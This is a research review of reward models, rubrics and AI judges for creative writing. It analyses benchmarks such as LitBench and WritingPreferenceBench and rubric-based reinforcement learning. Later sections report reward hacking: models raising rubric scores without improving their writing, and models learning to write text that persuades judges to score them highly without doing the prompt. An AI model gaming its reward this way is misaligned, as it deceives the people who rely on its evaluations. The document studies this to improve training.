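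The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the pairs and fitted a weight to each feature. This predicted 61.2% of held-out choices. One of the largest positive weights was for detailed internal thoughts and emotional self-reflection, which sounds more like the stated version of Ruth's grief than the implied one. The largest weight in magnitude was negative, for first-person narration that stays with the narrator's perspective. Voters therefore seem to have disfavored first-person narration, although the names of the features are only guesses from examples. The 17-point difference from the trained models isn't an articulability gap, because 32 features from a general-purpose embedding are far from the best set of criteria anyone could state.

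### From old votes to new stories

Accuracy on LitBench might not carry over to stories written by language models, which a reward model scores during training. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A total of 46 people in the United States and Britain then compared the stories that the scalar model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, with 10 to 13 readers per pair.

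The readers chose the model's top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. An earlier version of *LitBench* put the split at 57% to 41%, noted the roughly 40% disagreement, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. This lead is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. With about 460 choices, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 61%, and the range is wider if some pairs were much easier than others.

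The model may be poor at judging machine-written stories because it learned from human ones. Readers may also have disagreed about which story was better, since stories that one language model writes for the same prompt can be very alike. Counting how often the model chose the story that most of a pair's readers preferred would help to separate these explanations.

### Learning from an editor's changes

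Editing produces a different kind of preference label. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers then edited. The edited version counts as preferred, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The two versions share a subject, characters and many words, so genre and posting time can't explain the label. If an editor deleted "Her grief was overwhelming" from Ruth's story, the two versions would differ mainly in restraint.

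The Writing Quality Reward Model, its developers' best, is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models they also trained, and it gives scores without reasons. They tested it on 4,729 pairs from five sources. The LitBench researchers later tested their own best reward model on the same sources.

| Source of pairs | Writing Quality Reward Model | Pangram, an AI-text detector | o3, untrained judge | Model trained on LitBench |
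|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing against AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 50.2% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 47.2% |
| AI paragraphs and expert edits | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| Crowd votes on chatbot answers | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 53.8% |
| **Average of the five** | **74.3%** | **65.0%** | **64.3%** | **53.1%** |

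The Writing Quality Reward Model's average of 74.3% overstates how well it judges quality. The first row makes up a fifth of that average, and a detector of machine writing gets every pair in it right without measuring quality. Without that row, the reward model averages 67.9% and the detector 56.2%. The third row is better evidence that the reward model learned more than how to spot machine writing, since it beats the detector there by 16 points. Untrained judges can fail badly on the first row because they favor machine writing. GPT-4o picked the preferred text in only 7.5% of those pairs.

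The fourth row is the closest to a test of subtle differences, since trained writers produced both texts. The model trained on edits and the model trained on upvotes both scored about 67% on it. Several of the Llama models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained scored between 35% and 43%. A model that scores this far below chance has detected a real difference between the authors' writing and the students' but scores the wrong texts higher, perhaps because it favours smoother prose.

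In other tests, models seem to learn mostly to predict the kind of label they were trained on. The model trained on upvotes was near chance on expert edits, and the model trained on edits was near chance on crowd votes. Testing the Writing Quality Reward Model on LitBench's stories would complete the comparison.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among new texts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and models trained on the editors' changes produced 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked the first draft, a random revision, and the revision that the reward model scored highest. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions, because a random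 revision ranked only slightly better than the draft.

The reward model's preferences matched the writers' 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer can therefore use the score gap as a rough guide to how much to trust the model's choice. The model agreed more often with the majority of the three writers than with any one of them, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were disagreements between writers.

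The model also responds to small changes. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid all the edits to each test paragraph and reapplied them one at a time, and the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit. In training, the model had seen only the unedited and fully edited versions. But the editors cut clichés and repetition as well as over-explained feelings, and a model could detect that a cliché was removed without detecting restraint. A separate result for the edits that restored subtext would be more informative.

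### Trained raters and matched texts

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals and cover letters. Eleven raters trained for eight hours on a scoring guide and then scored texts from 0 to 3. A text scored 3 if it was original and good enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, and 1 if it was formulaic.

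The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. They kept a pair only if the marks differed by at least one point, at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better, and the texts did not differ greatly in length. This filtering was meant to leave pairs where the choice was mostly a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* reports that scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, untrained judges averaged 53.9%, and generative reward models that reason first achieved 81.8%.

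The first of these three figures is an average over four models and the second over 14, both in two languages. The third is the result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone. Comparing every model's published English results would be fairer.

| Kind of model | Models | English average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 4 | 52.3% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
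| Untrained judge | 14 | 55.5% | 46.4% | 68.7% |
| Generative reward model with reasoning | 3 | 67.0% | 56.8% | 81.8% |

The three generative models average 64.6% across both languages, so their lead over the scalar models falls from 29 points to 12, and most of that 12-point lead comes from one model. The best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, as high as a generative model with twice as many parameters.

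Some of the figures also need checking. Two scalar models with different base models and sizes have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The discussion in *Beyond Correctness* puts the best bilingual reward model at 62.5%, although its results show one at 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 44.7% for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons before judging. Judging by the underlying fractions, that result appears to come from the Chinese pairs, where the comparable figure for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is 73.3%. Reasoning first evidently does not guarantee a good result, and an independent rerun of the 81.8% result would be valuable.

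The texts are also less well matched in length than the design suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of this difference, but the medians differ too, at 962 and 792 words. A rule that always picks the longer text might well beat the average scalar model, and its accuracy would be a useful baseline.

*Beyond Correctness* emphasizes how widely accuracy varies between genres, with one scalar model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, and these two models would have got 2 and 9 of them right. Random guessing on 11 pairs would typically give a score about 15 points away from 50%. The variation in English fiction is harder to attribute to chance, because fiction covers 15 of the benchmark's 51 categories.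 RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.6% there and RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.9%. The two models with duplicated results both have 33.9%, which would mean that at least one of them usually preferred the stories that raters had rated lower.

The paired texts in this benchmark also differ too much in quality for very fine distinctions to explain low accuracy. The preferred English texts have an average mark of 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so a typical pair has one publishable text and one between competent and formulaic. Models that struggle with these pairs are unlikely to do better with two stories that both deserve a 3.

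### Newer judges on the same pairs

The judges in *Beyond Correctness* are models from 2025. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests some newer ones on LongJudgeBench, a collection of tests for language models that judge long documents. Its creative writing test uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, and each judge evaluates every pair in both orders.

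| Judge | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, with rubric | Pairs where swapping the order changed the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 60.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
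| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The average without a rubric is 57.7%, slightly above the 55.5% for the older judges in English. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since LongJudgeBench includes Chinese pairs and has a smaller sample, but they give little evidence that newer general-purpose models predict these raters' taste much better.

Judges with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. A judge that changes its choice when the order of the texts changes is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 163 of the 263 pairs. On the other 100, its accuracy implies that it got 72 right. Kimi-K2.6 kept the same choice on 235 pairs but got only about 133 of them right, or 57%. DeepSeek's mistakes came mostly from the order of the texts, whereas Kimi had a stable preference that often differed from the raters'. A developer could improve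 DeepSeek's results by ignoring its choice whenever it changes with the order, although the pairs that remain are probably mostly the easier ones.

Giving the judges a rubric hardly changed their average accuracy, which rose from 57.7% to 57.8%. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, and most of the others lost a little. A rubric helped much more on some of LongJudgeBench's other tasks. On one set of research reports, average accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Criteria such as coverage and readability seem to help judges recognize a good report more than style criteria help them recognize a good story.

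### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

*LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* seem to disagree about the value of written reasoning. *LitBench* found that training a generative reward model to reason before judging Reddit stories lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes from the 81.8% result that predicting taste may require reasoning.

Only *LitBench* isolates the effect of reasoning, by training models on the same pairs with and without rationales. *Beyond Correctness* compares finished models that differ in many other ways. Its three generative reward models all reason before judging, yet their English results differ by 25 points. Among its untrained judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%.

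Other comparisons between finished models favor scalar models over generative ones. On the writing prompts in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a scalar model scored 67.7% and a generative verifier 62.4%. *RMGAP* suggests that long texts contain more incidental variation in formatting and phrasing, which may distract generative models.

The labels could still explain some of the disagreement. A Reddit reader can upvote a story because the last line made them laugh. The raters for WritingPreferenceBench had studied a scoring guide, whose criteria for fiction included consistent characters, originality, and showing events instead of telling the reader about them. A model that works through such criteria before answering might agree with these raters more often than with Reddit voters.

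This is only a hypothesis, and part of the case for it is weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues write that the raters marked creativity, style and emotional resonance separately, but the scoring guide in *Beyond Correctness* calls for one holistic mark, with the criteria as background. The raters may have considered each criterion separately, but their marks don't show whether they did.

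The LongJudgeBench results are also some evidence against the hypothesis. If judging by criteria made a model more likely to match the labels, a rubric should have helped, but on average it didn't, although the rubric may not have matched the one the raters studied. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B is a fairer test of reasoning because the model and labels stay the same. This raised accuracy without a rubric by 2.3 points, or 12 more correct answers out of 526, which is too small a gain to support a firm conclusion.

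How a model learns to reason may matter more than the labels. LitBench's researchers trained their model to reproduce rationales from GPT-4.1, which was only 70% accurate on these stories. The trained model reached 72%, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also uses preferences derived from Reddit votes. Its models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which can reward reasoning that leads to the right verdict, were more accurate than models that gave only an answer. Copying another model's reasoning helped less. This suggests that reasoning can help to predict votes, though the study measured accuracy against the verdicts of a model fine-tuned on votes. However, the models that gave only an answer did better when they were used to train other models.

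The rationales in the work on expert edits helped for a different reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a rationale for each training example, then used the rationales to train two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One version learned to write a rationale along with its verdict. The other read the rationale during training but neither read nor wrote one when tested.

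| Training on pairs only | Average on the five sources |
|---|---|
| No rationales | 57.6% |
| Model writes a rationale with its verdict | 67.3% |
| Model reads rationales during training only | 70.2% |

The model that wrote nothing when judging gained the most, so at least some of the benefit came from training on the rationales rather than from reasoning while judging. More than half of each gain comes from the 144 pairs of stories from *Art or Artifice?*, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. The small model trained without rationales still had a higher average than either model trained with them. Human-written rationales may be better training data than a model's guesses, and *EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models on human critiques for this reason.

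Testing the hypothesis about labels would require collecting two sets of labels for the same stories. One group of readers would simply choose the story they preferred, and another would study a rubric first. Researchers would then train one base model four times, on each set of labels with and without reasoning, keeping the number of pairs and the training method the same. The quantity of interest is:

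label effect = (gain from reasoning on rubric-trained labels) − (gain from reasoning on untrained readers' labels)

If the labels explain the disagreement, the gain should be clearly positive. Repeating the experiment with copied rationales and with reinforcement learning would test the rival explanation, that the gain depends more on the training method than on the labels. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses part of this design on Netflix data, keeping the human labels fixed and comparing direct verdicts with verdicts that follow an explanation.

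The researchers would also have to allow for how consistent each group is. Suppose that a model matches the shared verdict with probability a, and each rater follows that verdict with probability p, as in the earlier calculation of the noise ceiling. Then:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (2p − 1) × (a − 0.5)

If reasoning raises a by 6 points, the measured gain is about 5.4 points when p is 0.95 but only 3 points when p is 0.75. Raters who have studied a rubric together will probably agree more often than casual readers. Reasoning would then appear to help more on their labels even if the true gain were the same for both groups, so the researchers should divide each measured gain by 2p − 1 before comparing them.

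## Experiments that train language models on criteria and learned rewards

Every test so far has used existing texts. During training, though, the language model keeps changing its writing in whatever way raises the score.

### A quality that the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied rewards that cover only some of the things people care about. They assumed that more of each thing is better and that limited resources eventually force a trade-off between them. An optimiser can then increase the reward by taking resources away from whatever the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which pursuing an incomplete reward for long enough makes people worse off without limit.

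A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a story's value depends on its imagery (a), its plot (b) and how much it leaves the reader to infer (c), and that a writer has a fixed amount of space to divide between them:

true value = √a + √b + √c, where a + b + c = 3

The best division is (1, 1, 1), which is worth 3. Suppose the reward is only √a + √b and training starts from a writer who leaves too much unsaid.

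| a | b | c | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The reward rises at every step. The true value also rises at first, because the early stories needed more imagery and plot, but then falls below where it started. Most of the drop comes late. Cutting c from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the true value by 0.06, and cutting it from 0.5 to zero lowers it by another 0.49. A developer therefore loses much less by stopping slightly too late than by training until the reward stops rising.

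With logarithms instead of square roots, the sum ln a + ln b + ln c is 0 at (1, 1, 1) and falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero, so the loss has no limit. How large the loss should be depends on whether other qualities can make up for the missing one. A story with no subtext might still be decent, but one with no coherence probably isn't.

The argument holds only if improving some qualities makes others worse. If a weak writer can improve its imagery, plot and restraint all at once, a reward for the first two needn't harm the third. But prose often does involve a trade-off. Adding "Her grief was overwhelming" to Ruth's story makes it clearer but leaves the reader less to infer.

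Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people do better if they keep revising the reward, or if the reward discourages changes to things it doesn't include. Developers already do a rough version of the latter when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point.

### Gains measured by other models

Most of the experiments below use a similar kind of reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Only score differences within the group affect training. If a model never leaves grief unstated, a yes-or-no criterion that rewards leaving it unstated has no effect, because every response fails it.

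In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, by language models, or by the two together. They used it to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples. The first stage of training focused on following instructions, and the second on creative and social tasks. They separated the stages because training on strict constraints and open-ended writing together often lowered overall performance.

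Their rewards go beyond a weighted sum. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the credit for all the others, further improvement on a quality earns less credit once a response does well enough on it, and the reward can include interactions between pairs of criteria. The example of restraint and cues required an interaction of this kind.

The trained model gained 4.1 points on Creative Writing V3 and 4.5 on WritingBench, two benchmarks on which language models score the writing. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, slightly above that of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Rubric training can therefore raise scores from other judges as well as from the one that gave the rewards, though these scores don't measure whether readers like the writing more.

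One of the rubrics, for a style called "Plain Narrative", comes close to rewarding restraint. Its criteria include understated emotion, concrete physical detail and short, plain sentences, and it counts cliché as a failure. As an example of the resulting style, Huang and colleagues print an answer to a question about when the speaker felt most alive. The answer is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", and in its first sentence "the alpine wind ceased its whisper". A talking mountain and a whispering wind are hard to reconcile with the rubric. One example can't show how the model usually writes, but this one shows that training with a criterion for restraint doesn't always produce restrained writing.

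### Gains that people confirmed

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using a separate rubric for each writing request. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposed 15 to 20 qualities that might matter for the request, merged them into 5 to 8, and described what a text would have to do to earn each range of marks. The reward was the marks earned divided by the marks available.

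The writing model was also given the rubric before it started writing. In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B wrote five responses to each of 15,000 requests, and the writing model learned to imitate the one that scored best on the rubric. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more requests. The table gives WritingBench scores for the smaller model and compares the three-step rubrics with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step.

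| Training | All writing | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, no rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation with one-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Most of the overall gain came from training the model to imitate good examples with a rubric in view, before any reinforcement learning. Part of the benefit may come from telling a model what the request calls for. Zhao and colleagues also used rubrics as feedback for other models without training them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's benchmark score rose from 0.796 to 0.864 when it revised its responses using generated criteria, matching the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning mattered more in literature and art, where it added 0.13 with the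 one-step rubrics and 0.07 with the three-step ones.

Four experts then marked anonymised responses. Their average mark rose with training from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. The experts marked more harshly than the benchmark's own judge, but their marks showed about nine-tenths of the improvement that the judge's marks did. This supports the judge's finding that the texts met the criteria better after training. However, the experts used the same criteria and the same way of adding up marks as the model judges, so their marks would also have missed any quality the criteria left out.

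*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a method in which the judge compares responses in pairs and adds new criteria during training, so the model has less time to learn to exploit any one list. The method requires no human labels and no stronger model to learn from. Earlier methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred steps, while this one kept improving past 1,000. On creative writing, the trained model's outputs were preferred to the base model's 70.5% of the time. The abstract doesn't identify who or what judged the outputs, but the lay summary attributes a figure of 70% to human readers, so the two are probably the same result. Neither gives the number of readers or comparisons.

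*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest human test of a reward for stories. The researchers trained a generative reward model to compare two continuations of a story, discuss their coherence, originality and emotional effect, and then choose one. They report starting with more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, who gave their preferences but no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasons. The researchers kept its reasoning only when it chose the screenwriters' preferred continuation with the pair shown in both orders, which left about 1,400 pairs for the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, and on others where several language models agreed on the better continuation, made the reward model more accurate.

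On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest version of the judge matched the labels 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. Li and colleagues then used that version to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline and character profiles. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's continuations at random as a reference, and gave each of the others a reward of +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. People compared the resulting stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

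| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence here that a learned reward can improve fiction in ways that people notice, because both models had the same earlier training. The third row is weaker evidence of the reward's effect, because the model had also been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on this exact task.

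A judge with 68% accuracy can teach a writer a lot because many weak corrections can add up to a large improvement. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to one another, 68 of every 100 comparisons push the writer in the right direction and 32 in the wrong one, for a net push of 36. At 54% accuracy, the net push is only 8. Mistakes that always favour the same thing also add up, and the writer learns to exploit them.

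When Li and colleagues changed only the reward model, people still preferred stories from the model trained with the generative reward model over those from the model trained with the scalar one 62.7% of the time. But the scalar reward model was right only 54% of the time, which makes it a weak baseline. On LitBench's Reddit stories, scalar models did as well as generative ones, at 78%. Li and colleagues also describe human labels in their main text, but say in an appendix that the preference data came from annotations by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. If most of the labels came from models, the generative reward model learned less from screenwriters than the main text suggests, though people still preferred the stories it helped produce.

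### How rubric scores go wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two ways a rubric score can rise without the writing getting better. First, the judge may credit a response with meeting a criterion when more reliable judges say it doesn't. For instance, it might accept a kettle that "sighs with sorrow" as understated emotion. Second, the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric favours responses that judges without a rubric consider worse overall. A story might earn full marks for five telling objects in a row, for instance, because no criterion covers excess. A stronger judge can fix the first problem, but the second requires a better rubric.

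*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the gap opens during training. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The researchers used the stronger judge only for these checks because it cost 20 times as much.

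On the medical questions, both judges' marks rose at first. The stronger judge's mark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's mark fell about 22 points from its peak. The worked example shows the same pattern, with the true value rising and then falling while the reward only rises. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would make a judge's marks always too high or always too low, and couldn't by itself make one curve fall while the other rose.

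To fix this, they ignore a random part of the rubric at each step. All the responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable, but no single criterion is sure to be rewarded at the next step. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
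|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline more than it raises the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than dropping half the criteria and continuing to train. The method is useful because developers often don't know where that point is. Results also varied with model size, and the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions when half the criteria were dropped.

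Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward much the same quality and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, so the reward for that quality usually remains. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which further improved the stronger judge's marks.

None of this helps with a quality that isn't in the rubric. In the worked example, dropping a or b at random would change how the writer divides its effort between imagery and plot, but the writer would still get no reward for leaving anything to the reader. Someone has to notice that this quality is missing and add it to the rubric.

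Huang and colleagues wrote a rubric by hand to penalise reward hacking. Their model had learned early in training to exploit particular criteria, so they examined responses with suspiciously high scores and sorted the tricks into types for the new rubric to cover. They report that adding it prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs and let them train for longer. Such a rubric only covers tricks that someone has already found.

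The two-judge check is also less useful for fiction because it depends on a second judge that is clearly better than the first. The newer general-purpose models tested on WritingPreferenceBench agreed with human raters only about 58% of the time. If neither judge can reliably tell restraint from flatness, both could give rising scores while the stories get worse.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

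Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on a research post from Meta, describes how Meta's researchers tried to find out what a rubric is missing by comparing expert writing with a model's attempt at the same section. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a language model write a replacement of roughly the same length. Then they asked language models which version was better.

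The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. According to Novaknown, Meta found that these rubrics tended to penalise authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency. This is a serious problem for subtle fiction, which depends on such omissions. A judge using a rubric with a criterion for "conveys the character's grief" could easily give full marks to the version of Ruth's story that states the grief and mark the version that implies it as incomplete.

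To fix this, Meta's researchers kept revising the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert sections scored higher than the model's. In a preliminary test on 52 sections, seven rounds of revision moved the experts from an average of 4.2 points behind the model to 2.76 points ahead on papers set aside for checking. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics and repeated the process to find weaknesses in the improved model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, presents the approach as a way to improve how AI research agents communicate.

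The method assumes that the expert's version is better, which will usually be true, though many published papers have poor introductions. The rubric writer can also succeed more easily with a rubric that picks up marks of human authorship, as the detector of machine writing tested earlier did, than with one that describes good writing. Both kinds of rubric can favour the experts, so the scores alone don't distinguish them.

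Training raised the model's score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2 on Meta's own rubrics, where human writing counts as 10. The next-best model scored 6.8. The trained model's sections of papers reached 9.6, but its Wikipedia articles only rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. The reported scores came from a different model than the one used in training, but the rubrics came from the same process, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics might favour their model.

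In 18 comparisons, researchers read sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had produced them, and they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In another 20 comparisons, readers preferred the trained model's story 19 times. If the judgements were independent, neither result is likely to be luck, because readers choosing at random would favour the trained model this strongly only about once in 1,500 tries for the papers and once in 50,000 for the stories.

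So the training very probably improved the model's stories. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed that they had "solved the AI slop problem", a popular name for bland machine writing. The human tests can't support that claim, because they compared the trained model only with the model before training. The only evidence that its writing comes close to that of experts is from Meta's rubrics.

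### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human raters, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then trained language models against the smaller judges and used the large model to score their outputs.

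After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the large model about equally well on a fixed set of responses, but they produced very different results when used as rewards. When language models were trained with the direct judges, their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from the large model kept falling. Giving the direct judges rubrics written by the large model didn't solve the problem. Language models trained with the reasoning judges also received high scores from the large model, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that these language models had learned to write text that persuaded a judge to give a high score without doing what the prompt asked.

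The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judged a small Llama model trained this way better than Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses. Even so, this is the clearest reason to treat gains measured only by a second model as provisional, since a few human readers would have given a very different result.

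*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on story pairs from LitBench, and it matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They treated this judge as the standard, used its verdicts to train smaller judges, and trained language models to write stories that the smaller judges preferred. The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate, but those that answered directly led to the higher-rated story-writing model in seven of eight matched settings.

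A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the writer it trained. When the researchers saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training, the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a higher-rated writer than the final version with 82.3%. Writers trained with reasoning judges also declined more from their peak ratings, losing an average of 130 Elo points by the end, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

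In both studies, the judges that did best as rewards worked the same way as the standard judge, which reasons in the work by Liu and colleagues and answers directly in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Two studies can't establish that this similarity caused the results, particularly as the reasoning and direct judges were also trained differently. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* suggests a similar explanation, that the direct judges may share preferences with the standard judge because both came from the same family of models.

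They also tried a second judge, another Qwen model, on 80 pairs of stories by the best-rated writers from two settings. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings imply that the standard judge would prefer the writer trained by a direct judge about 69% of the time in the first setting and 82% in the second. The second judge preferred that writer's story in 17 of 40 pairs in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second. That total, 42 of 80, is too close to half to confirm the original result, and no human readers compared the stories.

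The same limitation applies to a finding about the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The writer trained with the weakest penalty tested reached the highest peak rating, above 1,100, compared with less than 400 for the strongest. The penalty may have held the writer back more than it protected it, but a weaker penalty also gives the writer more freedom to exploit any blind spots in the standard judge.

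In one setting, 94% of the saved stories by the best-rated writer trained with a direct judge opened with the same line, a problem that can be detected without a judge. The judge compared two stories written for the same prompt and never saw the rest, so it could not penalize an opening for appearing in hundreds of others. The reward therefore left out variety across stories, just as it left out c in the worked example. A person who reads a single pair would also miss the repetition, but someone who reads a released model's stories every week would soon notice its stock phrases.

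## Reports from annotators and from readers of released models

Most of the people who notice a model's stock phrases are annotators and readers, and their reports are anecdotes from their own experience. These can show how someone applied a criterion on an actual job, or which habits of a model's prose annoy people who read a lot of it. They are poor evidence of how common those practices or complaints are, because people with striking stories are the most likely to tell them. Nor can they establish what caused a model's style, since the writers rarely know how its developers trained it.

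### Counting exclamation marks

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data labelers for "The Human Skill That Eludes AI", an article in *The Atlantic* of 17 March 2026. According to RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026), the AI leaders she spoke to openly said they had not yet built a model that writes well in a fully human sense. In a companion post, *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026), she mentions a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a training-data supplier, who was told to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction on its "factuality".

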